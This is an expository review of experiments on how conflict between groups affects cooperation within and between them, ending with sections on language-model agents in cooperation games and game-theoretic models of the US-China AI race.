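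De Dreu and colleagues recommend that third parties weaken the leadership, communication and infrastructure that attackers use to coordinate. Following this advice requires knowing which side is the attacker, but Fog notes that in a long conflict both groups use offensive and defensive tactics and rarely agree on who started it.

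## Choosing between a local and a global public good

Rivals often need to cooperate after their conflict ends. *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (Beekman, Cheung and Levely, 2014) gives the examples of parties that form a coalition after an election and a country that reunites after a civil war. It also cites Bosnia, where Muslims and Christians had separate schools and fire departments two decades after the Balkan wars. Each community was paying for a local public good when both could have shared a global one. Experimenters study this choice by having each person divide money between a private account, a fund for their own group and a fund for all groups.

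### Two funds and one budget

This example again uses the returns from the game of Gross and colleagues, with two groups of four whose members have 20 units each. Each unit contributed to the local good becomes two units shared by the giver's group, and each unit contributed to the global good becomes three units shared by all eight players.

| Effect of one contributed unit | Giver | Giver's three teammates together | Other group together | All eight players together |
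|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local fund | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Global fund | −0.625 | +1.125 | +1.5 | +2 |

Giving to the local fund costs the giver less and benefits the giver's group more, so the global fund is better only if one also counts what the other group receives.

The next table shows what each member of a group earns if all four members put everything into the same fund.

| | Other group gives locally | Other group gives globally |
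|---|---|---|
| Own group gives locally | 40 | 70 |
| Own group gives globally | 30 | 60 |

Each member earns 10 units more if their own group gives to the local good rather than the global one, whatever the other group does. But if both groups give locally, everyone earns 20 units less than if both give globally. If each group acts as a single player, this is a prisoner's dilemma, although neither group can take anything from the other.

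How much must a person care about outsiders to prefer the global fund? With the same weights as before, *t* for a teammate's earnings and *r* for an outsider's, a unit given locally is worth 0.5 × (1 + 3*t*) to the giver, and a unit given globally is worth 0.375 × (1 + 3*t* + 4*r*). The global fund is the better of the two when

*r* > (1 + 3*t*) / 12.

A player who values teammates as much as herself (*t* = 1) prefers the global fund only if she values an outsider's unit at more than a third of her own. A player who places no value on outsiders' earnings would prefer it only if the experimenter more than quadrupled global contributions. If the experimenter exactly quadruples them, each teammate receives 0.5 units from either fund, so a player prefers the global fund if she values outsiders' earnings at all.

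### How people respond to a better global fund

In *Only for my own neighborhood?*, Blackwell and McKee (2003) ran an early version of this game with groups that they formed at random and distinguished only by colour. Fellner and Lünser (2014) used letters instead and added a way to monitor contributions. In *Leveling up?*, Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019) summarise the findings of these and similar experiments. People give more to the local fund when a unit contributed creates the same total benefit in either fund, but they give significantly more to the global fund when a unit creates more benefit there.

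The preference for the local fund when both funds produce the same total return is weak evidence of loyalty, because the giver also loses less by giving locally. If a unit becomes two in either fund and there are two groups of four, the giver loses 0.5 units by giving it locally and 0.75 by giving it globally.

People still contribute to the local fund when the global fund is more productive. Beekman and colleagues report that Fellner and Lünser's participants gave a lot to the global fund when it created more in total, but moved towards the local fund as cooperation declined. Chakravarty and Fonseca grouped people by their taste in paintings and let teammates chat before playing. Their participants put a considerable share of their money into the local fund even when the global fund had a higher return, perhaps because the chat had strengthened their attachment to the group.

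Blackwell and McKee (2010), in *Is There a Bias Toward Contributing to Local Public Goods?*, found that participants in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan all gave significantly more to the small group's fund than to the large group's, although the pattern of giving differed between countries. In a cross-country study by Buchan and colleagues (2009), which Beekman and colleagues describe, contributions went to people in a later session instead of the current players, and the global account also benefited citizens of other countries. People gave more to the global account if they, or their country, had more exposure to globalization. Researchers can't assign that exposure at random, so people who already felt close to foreigners may have sought more contact with them.

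Gallier and colleagues tested whether real local ties make people less responsive to a better global fund. Their 616 participants lived in neighbourhoods of the same German metropolitan region and made their decisions online. Each belonged to a group of four neighbours within a larger group of eight, but only some learned that the other members of their small group were neighbours. According to the 2017 working paper, the local fund returned 0.5 per unit contributed to each of its four members, and the global (regional) fund returned either 0.25 or 0.5 to each of eight people. A unit given to the regional fund therefore produced either the same total benefit as a unit given to the local fund or twice as much.

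People gave more to the regional fund when its return was higher, and the increase was not significantly smaller among those who knew about their neighbours. Strong attachment to the neighbourhood led people to give more locally when they knew who would benefit, but they still responded to the higher regional return.

When both funds had a return of 0.5, a local contribution earned the giver and the neighbours no more than a global one, and four other people got nothing from it. Some participants still gave locally, including people who didn't know that the small group consisted of neighbours. Gallier and colleagues therefore warn against treating every inefficient local contribution as a sign of parochialism. Confusion or a habit of spreading money across the options could also lead people to give locally.

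The researchers compared only two regional returns, and the higher one also made giving cheaper, so the experiment does not show the point at which people switch. They caution that people may respond differently in places with sectarian divisions. The neighbourhoods they studied were not rivals, and the experiment did not set them against each other.

### After a contest between the groups

Beekman and colleagues did set groups against each other. They had 300 students in Prague play in groups of three. Most of the groups first played ten rounds of a lottery contest like the one in Nottingham, but members could not free ride because each proposed an amount and everyone in the group had to pay the median proposal. The groups spent about twice as much as selfish players would have, so two opposing groups together spent roughly the value of the prize.

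After the contest, groups played ten rounds of the game with two funds. Every player had 100 units in each round. Each unit put into the local fund became 1.5 units, which gave each of the three group members 0.5. Each unit put into the global fund became either two or three units, which gave each of the six players about 0.33 or 0.5, respectively. Some groups played with their opponents from the contest, while others played with a new group that had competed against a different opponent. For comparison, some groups played the game with two funds before any contest, but only with the lower global return.

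The table gives the average percentage of their money that players put into each account, along with their earnings per round. Each row covers ten pairs of groups.

| Global return and earlier contest | Kept | Local fund | Global fund | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, no contest | 59.2 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.33, against a different group | 48.3 | 10.1 | 41.6 | 146.6 |
| 0.33, against the same group | 46.4 | 15.0 | 38.6 | 146.1 |
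| 0.50, against a different group | 36.1 | 5.4 | 58.5 | 219.6 |
| 0.50, against the same group | 48.0 | 7.5 | 44.5 | 192.7 |

With the lower global return, groups that faced their former opponents gave almost twice as much to their local fund as groups that had not fought (*p* = 0.041). The difference of 7.3 percentage points is about as large as the standard deviation between pairs of groups. Groups that had fought someone else gave only 2.4 points more than groups that had not fought, which could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't clearly show that fighting alongside the same teammates was enough to raise local giving. The continued presence of the former opponents may also have mattered.

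With the higher return, former opponents gave 14 points (about 0.9 standard deviations) less to the global fund than groups that had fought someone else. The *p*-value for this difference is 0.059 in a comparison of pairs of groups and 0.039 in a regression on individuals. With the lower return, the difference was only 3 points and not significant.

Beekman and colleagues conclude that conflict reduces cooperation between groups, but they base this on comparing former opponents with people who had also been through a conflict. Former opponents gave slightly more to the global fund (38.6%) than groups that had not fought (33.2%), but the difference was not significant. Every group that played with the higher return had been through a conflict, so the experiment can't show whether fighting made former opponents less cooperative than they would otherwise have been.

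Former opponents showed their reluctance to help the other group mainly by keeping money for themselves rather than giving more to their own group. Of the 14 points they withheld from the global fund at the higher return, they kept about 12 and gave about 2 to the local fund.

When the global fund's return rose from 0.33 to 0.5, contributions to it increased by 16.9 points between groups that had not met before (*p* = 0.041), but by only 5.9 points between former opponents, which was not significant. Beekman and colleagues infer that a history of conflict weakens people's response to higher gains from cooperating. However, the 11-point difference between the two increases has a standard error of about 12 points, judging by the spread they report between pairs of groups, so the results suggest a weaker response but don't establish one.

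Former opponents responded somewhat to the higher return. They halved their local contributions, from 15.0% to 7.5% (*p* = 0.028), when the local fund stopped being better for their own group.

The lost cooperation reduced earnings mainly when the global fund paid the higher return. Former opponents then earned 64% of the possible maximum, compared with 73% for groups that had competed against someone else. At the lower return, the two sets of groups earned almost the same amount, about 10 units more per round than groups without a contest. That gain is small compared with the contest spending of around 50 units per player per round.

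The contest might have changed what people expected of the other group without changing how much they cared about that group. Beekman and colleagues argue that the differences should then have shrunk as new opponents got to know each other, but the differences stayed stable over ten rounds. This counts against a simple lack of information as the explanation, but it does not rule out self-confirming expectations, as when both groups give little because each expects little from the other.

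The Prague results also help show how much larger the global fund's total return must be before people switch to it. At the lower return, a unit given to the global fund created a third more in total than a unit given to the local fund, but each teammate received a third less from it. All groups still gave between 2.6 and 4.3 times as much to the global fund as to the local one. Since people in other experiments preferred the local fund when the totals were equal, a total that is a third larger may be more than enough to make people switch.

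### When helping the group harms outsiders

Experiments in Amsterdam suggest a much stronger preference for the local fund. In *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (2018), Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues placed students in teams of four and gave each student ten units. A unit was worth 1 to a player who kept it, 0.5 to each teammate if it went to the local fund, and 0.25 to each of the eight players in both teams if it went to the global fund.

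For half of the participants, each unit contributed to the local good also took 0.25 from every member of the other team, so that team lost one unit in total, as much as the giver's team gained. In the opening section's terms, local contributions were productive in the harmless version and transferring in this harmful one.

In the first experiment, participants (101 analysed) gave 37% of their money to the local fund when it was harmless and 28% when it harmed the other team (*p* = 0.04). In the second, with 174 people, the figures were 36% and 27% (*p* = 0.03). The prospect of harming the other team therefore reduced cooperation within the group by about a quarter.

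The reduction came from people who had chosen fair or generous splits when they divided imaginary points with a stranger. They gave about 20 percentage points less in the harmful version in the first experiment and 15 percentage points less in the second. More selfish participants gave the same amount in both versions. Some people in the second experiment also did a tiring mental task before they chose, to test whether they would avoid harm less when they had less capacity to think about it. The task had no detectable effect.

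Generous people may have been trying to maximise everyone's earnings, since both funds created equally large gains in the harmless version and only the global fund created any in the harmful version. A third experiment tested this by offering a harmless local fund, a harmful local fund and a global fund side by side. The 169 people in the analysis gave 29% to the harmless local fund, 9% to the harmful one and 21% to the global fund, and kept 40%. They gave no less to the harmless local fund when the global fund's return was 0.4 rather than 0.25. This suggests that they cared more about helping their own team without harming the other than about maximising everyone's earnings.

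The two local funds paid the team equally well, so the team could avoid doing harm without losing money, unlike in the experiments in *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality*.

Aaldering and colleagues' findings are compatible with those from Prague, where participants gave more to the local fund after a contest, because that fund harmed nobody. Conflict can make people more committed to their group, and they can still hold back when helping it hurts someone else. But the two studies' results differ on how attractive a global fund is.

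At a return of 0.4, a global unit in Amsterdam created 60% more in total than a local one. By the same calculation as in the earlier example, a player who valued teammates as much as herself needed to value an outsider's unit at only a quarter of her own to prefer the global fund. In Prague, at the lower return, she needed to value it at half. The global fund should therefore have been more popular in Amsterdam. Yet in the third experiment, people gave 38% to the two local funds combined and 21% to the global fund, and a better global return did not draw money away from the harmless local one. (The percentages combine both versions of the global fund.)

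Expectations could explain part of the difference. Participants in the third Amsterdam experiment expected their teammates to give 45% to the local funds and 17% to the global fund, and those who expected higher contributions to a fund gave more to it themselves. The Prague players spent ten rounds with the same people and could learn that others were giving globally. Presentation may also have mattered, since the Amsterdam instructions gave the teams names, while the Prague instructions referred to accounts A, B and C. The third Amsterdam experiment also had two local funds and one global fund, so anyone who split their money evenly among the funds would have given twice as much locally. No experiment has varied these features separately.

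The two results therefore do not support a fixed rule for how large the global return must be before people switch to the global good. A modest advantage may be enough if they expect others to give globally, but even a large one may not be enough if they expect others to give locally.

### An opponent but no prize

A group can also face an opponent without a contest for money. Stringhi, Gil-Gallen and Albertazzi tested whether this raises cooperation between two partners in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2025; revised in 2026 as *Unity Through Rivalry*). Their 94 participants in Nice played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each partner earned 32 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other 50. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing with the same partner. When a game ended, players moved to new partners.

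Half of the participants also competed against another pair. The pair with more points won but received no money for winning. Players learned only whether they had won, lost or tied.

| | Without opponents | With opponents | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round of each game | 38.7% | 54.9% | 0.033 |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 31.4% | 36.2% | 0.157 |
| All rounds, last quarter of decisions | 29.3% | 39.1% | 0.027 |

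The competition made people more willing to begin by cooperating, and its effect grew with experience. In Bornstein's repeated intergroup prisoner's dilemma, the effect of a rival group disappeared as players learned that contributing was unprofitable. Cooperating could be profitable in the experiment in Nice because a partner could reward it in later rounds.

The smaller effect across all rounds may come from how people responded when their partner defected. Stringhi and colleagues estimate that having opponents raised from 6% to 19% the share of players who cooperated until their partner defected and then never cooperated again.

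The scoring also gave pairs little reason to avoid one-sided defection. A pair earned 64 points when both partners cooperated, 62 when only one did and 50 when neither did. Mutual defection in first rounds fell from 37% to 22%, while one-sided defection hardly changed (49% and 47%).

The evidence comes from only three sessions in each condition, and participants repeatedly changed partners within a session, so there are fewer independent observations than participants. Wanting to win may also have mattered more than having an opponent, as with the gold star in Jordan and colleagues' study.

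Despite its original title, the experiment did not test whether a common enemy brings two rival groups together. The two partners who faced a common opponent were already on the same side, and there was no fund that both pairs could share. The Prague groups that met for the first time gave the most to the global fund, but they had faced different opponents. An experimenter could test the title's idea by having two former rivals compete together against a third group and then measuring how much they give to a fund that benefits both.

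## Tests outside the student laboratory

Most of the experiments so far involved small sums of money and groups that the researchers had just formed. Outside the laboratory, people contribute effort as well as money, and their groups may have been in conflict for generations.

*Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (Erev, Bornstein and Galili, 1993), an early test, compared orange pickers in competing teams with pickers who received group pay. Workers who share their pay are in a public goods game, because one person's extra effort raises everyone's earnings. Unlike players in the one-shot games, the pickers differed from each other, chose how hard to work and kept working together over time. Bornstein and Erev report that competition increased cooperation here too.

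The fruit pickers' extra effort under competition brought in more fruit, but the result does not show how much of the increase came from rivalry itself. Bornstein and Erev's evidence for a motivational effect comes from a different experiment. Competition between fruit pickers is also a poor guide to relations between groups with a history of violence, such as Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland.

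### Donations and lost letters in Belfast

The conflict in Northern Ireland has killed more than 3,000 people since the 1960s. In *Cooperation and conflict*, Silva and Mace (2014) measured generosity in Belfast among people who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers surveyed 940 people at their homes in 22 neighbourhoods, asked whether members of the other group had attacked or threatened them, and paid each person £5. Immediately afterwards, 466 of them could donate some or all of the money. The recipient, chosen at random, was the local Catholic primary school, the local Protestant one or the charity Save the Children.

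The researchers also left stamped letters on pavements, addressed to the invented charities CatholicAID, ProtestantAID and CancerAID. Posting one took a passer-by little time. The researchers analysed 832 letters, treating each neighbourhood's religious majority as its "own side".

| Recipient | People who donated | Letters that someone posted |
|---|---|---|
| Own side | 76.1% | 62.5% |
| Other side | 51.5% | 53.3% |
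| Neutral charity | 76.6% | 65.3% |

People supported their own side about as much as they supported a neutral charity, and they supported the other side less. The comparison is imperfect because a local school and an international charity do different things, but it suggests that the bias came mainly from withholding help from the other side.

This bias was stronger among people who had experienced more threat. People with the lowest threat levels had an estimated 64% chance of donating to the other side's school, compared with 20% for those with the highest. Letters addressed to the other side had a 70% chance of being returned in the least threatened neighbourhoods and a 30% chance in the most threatened.

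Generosity towards people's own side showed no such pattern. The estimated effect of threat was slightly positive for donations and negative for letters, but neither estimate differed clearly from zero. Overall, wealth predicted generosity better than threat did. People posted 72% of the letters in the least deprived neighbourhoods and 48% in the most deprived.

Threat may not have caused the difference in how people treated the other group. People who already disliked the other group may have been quicker to feel threatened by it or more likely to get into fights.

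In December 2012, Belfast City Council decided to fly the Union flag at City Hall on only 18 days a year. Protests by Protestants turned into months of riots. To follow changes over time, Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, repeated the donation experiment in two neighbourhoods where they had already worked. They had 49 decisions from before the riots and collected 77 during them and 102 afterwards.

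During the riots, average donations fell by £1.03 out of a possible £5. Donations to people's own schools fell the most, by £1.23, though this was significant only at the 10% level. They rose by £1.04 after the riots. The parochial altruism hypothesis instead predicts that people become more generous towards their own side during the conflict.

The evidence is thin, however. The 49 decisions from before the riots covered three recipients, or about 16 each. The study had no comparison neighbourhood that stayed calm, and the pre-riot interviews took place in May, while those during the riots took place in January. The season can't be the whole explanation, because overall donations were still lower in May and June 2013 than a year earlier. The riots may also have changed who was willing to open the door. After the riots, when the researchers kept count, only 8% of their attempts produced a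 completed survey.

Silva and Mace suggest that solidarity may bring a group no advantage in disputes about flags, schools and housing. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, every contribution helps a group against its rival, but a donation to a primary school does not help a group win a dispute about a flag. Some people may have made sacrifices for their side that the donations did not measure, such as protesting. The Belfast results therefore count against a general increase in generosity towards one's own community, but they do not show that people contributed less to the conflict itself.

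### Cooperation after war

Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalysed data from 16 studies of people who had lived through wars in places including Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Nepal and Georgia. People with more exposure to violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an index of cooperation that combined group membership, trust, voting and behaviour in experimental games.

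The effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation in games with people from participants' own village or group, and 0.04 and not significant in games with outsiders. Only four sets of results covered outsiders, while 12 covered insiders. In both the war studies and the first Belfast study, people with more exposure to conflict treated insiders and outsiders more differently, but in the war studies they were kinder to insiders, while in Belfast they were less kind to outsiders.

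Some of the best evidence comes from Sierra Leone, whose civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. Bellows and Miguel surveyed more than 10,000 households there, 44% of which had lost a member in the war. People from households that had directly experienced violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. In another study, victims shared more fairly than other people did when the recipient was from their own village, but not when the recipient was from a distant one. A third study found that young footballers who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates, but not to their opponents, and received more yellow and red cards.

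These outsiders were not necessarily enemies, since neither ethnic nor religious divisions were central to the war and the people in a distant village may have been victims too. Silva and Mace make the related objection that several war studies did not separate generosity towards one's own group from generosity in general.

Tajikistan's civil war was more like the conflict in Belfast, because people often fought their own neighbours. More than a decade later, people who had been more exposed to violence trusted others from their village less, especially where the opposing groups lived side by side. They also joined more local groups, where they could choose their company. This suggests that war can strengthen cooperation among people who see themselves as on the same side and weaken it within communities it divides.

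It is also unclear whether conflict between groups causes the increase in cooperation after war. Bauer and colleagues found similar effects among victims of crime. Violence of any kind may make people rely more on friends and neighbours, for example because they have lost their savings and would need help in an emergency. People could then cooperate more after a war without any sense of competition between groups.

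#### How selection and migration could mislead

A war could make a community look more cooperative without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose half of a village's 100 people are cooperative. During the war, 10 of the cooperative people and 30 of the others die or move away. Of the 60 who remain, 40 are cooperative, so their share has risen from 50% to 67%. A researcher who compared the village with one that escaped the war might conclude that violence makes people cooperate.

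Selection can also happen before the violence. Attackers may target community leaders, and cooperative people may be more likely to join a local defence force. Victims would then be more cooperative than their neighbours because they already were before the war.

Researchers have tried to rule out these explanations by comparing people within the same village, accounting for their wealth and status before the war, and studying people who were too young to have been community leaders. In Uganda, Christopher Blattman started from a list of prewar residents, traced the survivors and tried to account for those who had died. Bauer and colleagues found fairly similar effects across research methods, which makes selection less likely to explain all of them. None of the methods can fully exclude selection, because researchers cannot randomly assign exposure to violence.

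The comparisons also leave out any effect war has on everyone. If a whole country becomes less cooperative but victims change less than other people, a study comparing the two groups will find a positive effect of violence. One exception is a study of 50 older Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war, they were more likely to reject unfair offers, even at a cost to themselves, and to reward generous ones. The amounts they offered others did not change significantly. This readiness to punish resembles what Rebers and Koopmans observed when a rival group was present, but the Israeli study had no comparison group outside the war.

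### An evolutionary explanation

Choi and Bowles's model gives a possible explanation for why conflict might bring out cooperation. Altruists do worse than selfish members of their own group, but altruism can still spread if groups with many altruists tend to win wars and replace the losers. Hostility towards outsiders can spread with it, because groups that combine the two have an advantage in conflict.

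Critics object that people move between groups, which makes the groups so similar that none has much of an advantage. Another explanation, which doesn't involve competition between groups, is that our ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again, so they benefited from cooperating. People may still behave this way with strangers.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated both explanations, separately and together, in *Super-additive cooperation*. Each simulated population had 40 groups of 24 members, who played a game in pairs. Each player started with one unit. The first player could give any part of it to the second, who received double the amount. The second could then give any part of their own unit to the first, again doubled. Each player ended with two units if both gave everything, and with one if neither gave anything.

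A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Three kinds of response are important:

- *Escalating* players transfer more than their partner last transferred, whenever they can. Two of them end up giving everything.
- *De-escalating* players transfer less than their partner last transferred. Two of them end up giving nothing.
- *Ambiguous* players give more in response to a low transfer and less in response to a high one. For example, a player might respond to 0 with 0.3 and to 1 with 0.7, with the response rising evenly in between. Two such players settle at 0.5.

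When members of the same group played each other 100 times and groups did not compete, cooperation often spread at first but did not last. Once everyone opens by giving everything, they have no room to give more, so it hardly matters how strongly they would escalate. Their response rules can then drift at random, and some of these changes let ambiguous players do well. De-escalating players then displace the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapses. Increasing the number of interactions to 1,000 made little or no difference.

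Competition alone usually failed too. In these simulations, players met each partner only once, and groups with more resources were more likely to defeat and replace their rivals. Cooperation evolved only when three conditions held together:

- Relatively few members moved between groups (8 of 24 in each generation instead of 16).
- The outcome of a competition depended strongly on the difference in resources.
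- Members moved before playing the game rather than afterwards. Those who moved afterwards took their gains with them, so a cooperative group lost much of its advantage before it had to compete.

When the simulations combined repeated dealings inside groups with competition between them, cooperation often exceeded the sum of what the two produced separately. Repeated dealings made cooperation profitable, and competition favoured the groups in which cooperation had not collapsed. Even when everyone started out selfish, the combination produced cooperation under many more conditions than either mechanism alone, though not under all. The groups did not have to differ much, since differences between them made up only about 4% to 7% of the total variation in strategies.

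The combined model predicts that people will be generous with insiders at first and then escalate their giving, but will give outsiders little at first and then de-escalate. Players in the simulations could only help outsiders or decline to help them, so the model explains parochial cooperation but not a wish to harm outsiders.

#### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues tested the prediction with adults from two farming communities in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The participants played the same game once, anonymously, knowing only whether their partner belonged to their own community. Each received five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer. Before learning what the first player had given, the second player stated a response to every possible amount.

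The 36 first players with a partner from their own community gave much more than the 37 with a partner from the other one. Second players tended to transfer more than an insider had given and less than an outsider had given. The models that included only repeated dealings or only competition between groups had generally predicted small opening transfers and smaller ones in return, for insiders and outsiders alike.

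The match is impressive because the model predicted both whom people would favour and how they would respond to each amount. It is still indirect evidence about evolution, because people could have learned during their lifetimes to trust members of their own community. The study also covered only one pair of communities, whose territories were about 30 km apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. The experiment did not vary whether the groups were competing, so it cannot show that a rival makes people more cooperative with insiders.

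### The same comparison with language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) adapted the comparison for AI agents that used a language model to choose their moves. They tested three small, openly available models: Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b. All six agents in each tournament used the same model.

The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, they earned three points each if both cooperated and one point each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that agent earned nothing and the other earned five. The instructions called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the wording would not encourage cooperation. Every five rounds, the model drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it. Agents could also leave a match early.

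There were three kinds of tournament, each repeated five times per model:

- *Repeated interaction:* there were no teams, and each agent played all the others.
- *Group competition:* two teams of three competed, and agents played only members of the other team.
- *Combined:* two teams competed, and agents played both teammates and opponents.

The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative. Figures in brackets are for the first round of a match, when agents did not know who their partner was.

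| Tournament | Qwen3 | Phi4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | 22 (27) | 21 (29) | 50 (61) |
| Group competition | 23 (26) | 13 (29) | 59 (71) |
| Combined | 32 (39) | 43 (43) | 55 (65) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito cooperated most in the group competition. It did worse on questions about the rules and its opponents' behaviour, and Tonini and Galke suggest it did not understand the game well enough to play strategically.

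The instructions could explain much of the increase for the other two models. Tonini and Galke told agents to seek the highest personal score in the first tournament, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. When two teammates play, their team earns six points if both cooperate, five if one does and two if neither does. An agent that wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever that teammate does, even without a rival team. In the group competition, agents never met a teammate, so they did not have this reason to cooperate.

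The mix of partners could have had a large effect on cooperation rates. In the combined tournament, two of each agent's five matches were against teammates. If all matches were equally long, an agent that always cooperated with teammates and never with opponents would cooperate 40% of the time, close to Phi4's 43%. Agents in the combined tournament also had a reason to cooperate in the first round, because an unknown partner might be a teammate.

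The tournaments also did not separate the two mechanisms as cleanly as Efferson and colleagues' simulations did. Matches in the group competition could last for several rounds, so they involved repeated interaction too. A better test would give agents the same goal and the same partners in every tournament and vary only whether their team competed against another.

Tonini and Galke acknowledge that larger models, other games or different wording could produce different results. Experiments with a single group support this caution, though they do not show how agents respond to a rival group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free riders in public goods games. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation among agents in such games fell over ten rounds, and often fell faster when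 instructions were in Vietnamese rather than English.

There is also little evidence on whether AI agents overspend in contests as people do. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, found 15 studies that compared language models with people or with human results in strategic games, but none on lottery contests. Teo is an independent researcher, and the search was preliminary. *Not Yet* (2026) compares language models with people in a different contest, Colonel Blotto, in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. People outperformed the models, but little can be inferred from this about how much agents would spend to win a prize.

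Teo argues that language models should play close to the theoretical prediction in well-known games, because their training data contain the solutions. If so, a team of agents in the Nottingham contest would spend about 250 points, compared with the 1,035 that teams of people spent. But a study that Teo lists found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Selfish players would never cooperate in that game, and its solution is at least as well known as that of a lottery contest.

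## Which of these games the AI race resembles

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI systems. Each side is a bloc made up of a state and the firms and allied states that coordinate with it on AI. Members of a bloc decide separately how much to contribute, for example by sharing research, paying subsidies or forgoing sales to the other side. The race is therefore a team game, but the experiments show that this alone does not determine whether more cooperation inside the blocs is good for anyone.

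### A payoff account of two blocs

The following account is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Two blocs have four members each, and every member starts with 20 units. Each contributed unit can have four effects:

- It costs the contributor 1 unit.
- It brings the contributor's bloc 2 units, shared equally among the four members.
- It takes *h* units from the rival bloc by weakening its economic or military position.
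- It adds *d* units to the loss that each of the eight members can expect from an AI disaster. If the contribution makes AI safer, *d* is negative.

The contributor's own payoff changes by −0.5 − *d*. The contributor's bloc gains 1 − 4*d* in total, and all eight members together gain 1 − *h* − 8*d*.

Three versions differ only in *h* and *d*. In *productive investment* (*h* = 0.4, *d* = 0), members build useful products that take some customers from the rival's firms. In a *fight for advantage* (*h* = 1.6, *d* = 0), most of what one bloc gains comes from the other. In a *hasty race* (*h* = 0.4, *d* = 0.2), the work is as productive as in the first version, but members skip safety tests to save time.

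| Effect of one contributed unit | Contributor | Contributor's whole bloc | Rival bloc | All eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive investment | −0.5 | +1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Fight for advantage | −0.5 | +1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Hasty race | −0.7 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −1 |

Suppose that stronger cooperation raises a bloc's average contribution from 10 units to 15. Each member then ends with these amounts:

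| | Both blocs give 10 | One gives 15, the other 10 | Both blocs give 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive investment | 26 | 31 and 24 | 29 |
| Fight for advantage | 14 | 19 and 6 | 11 |
| Hasty race | 10 | 11 and 4 | 5 |

A bloc that mobilises alone gains in all three versions. If both mobilise, everyone is better off in the productive-investment version and worse off in the other two. The hasty race has the worst outcome, even if nobody in it wants to harm the other side.

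With *h* at 0.4, contributions leave the eight members worse off as a whole once *d* exceeds 0.075, but each bloc still gains from its own contributions until *d* reaches 0.25. Between those values, the race is an intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.25, a bloc does better to stop contributing even if its rival continues.

Safety research, a global public good, can have the opposite problem. Suppose the only effect of spending a unit on it is to reduce each member's expected loss by 0.2. The eight members together gain a net 0.6 units, but the bloc that pays loses a net 0.2. A bloc whose members cared only about each other would therefore pay for haste but not for safety.

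### What the published models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

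The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which capability varies between 0 and 2, so luck and skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Probability of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
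| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information raises the risk here because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and reducing enmity. Rivalry between blocs could lead teams to merge but also increase enmity. If five teams merged into two while enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the risk with full information would fall only from 45% to 42%.

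*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can see how much the other knows. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state gets 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

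A state that is behind usually waits if enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable and hostile state that is behind cuts corners instead, and the danger falls if it catches up. Making the technology safer can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. If the chance is above about 20%, they can settle on waiting or using safer versions.

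Two models from 2026 show how self-interest could lead to restraint. In one, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they fear losing the race more, both race. In between, they may face something like the assurance game, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.

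Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Danger arises when their AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. At low risk, only racing is stable; at intermediate risk, either racing or lasting restraint can be; and at high risk, only restraint is. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two-bloc account above has no intermediate case because it assumes that a contribution has the same effect whatever the rival does.

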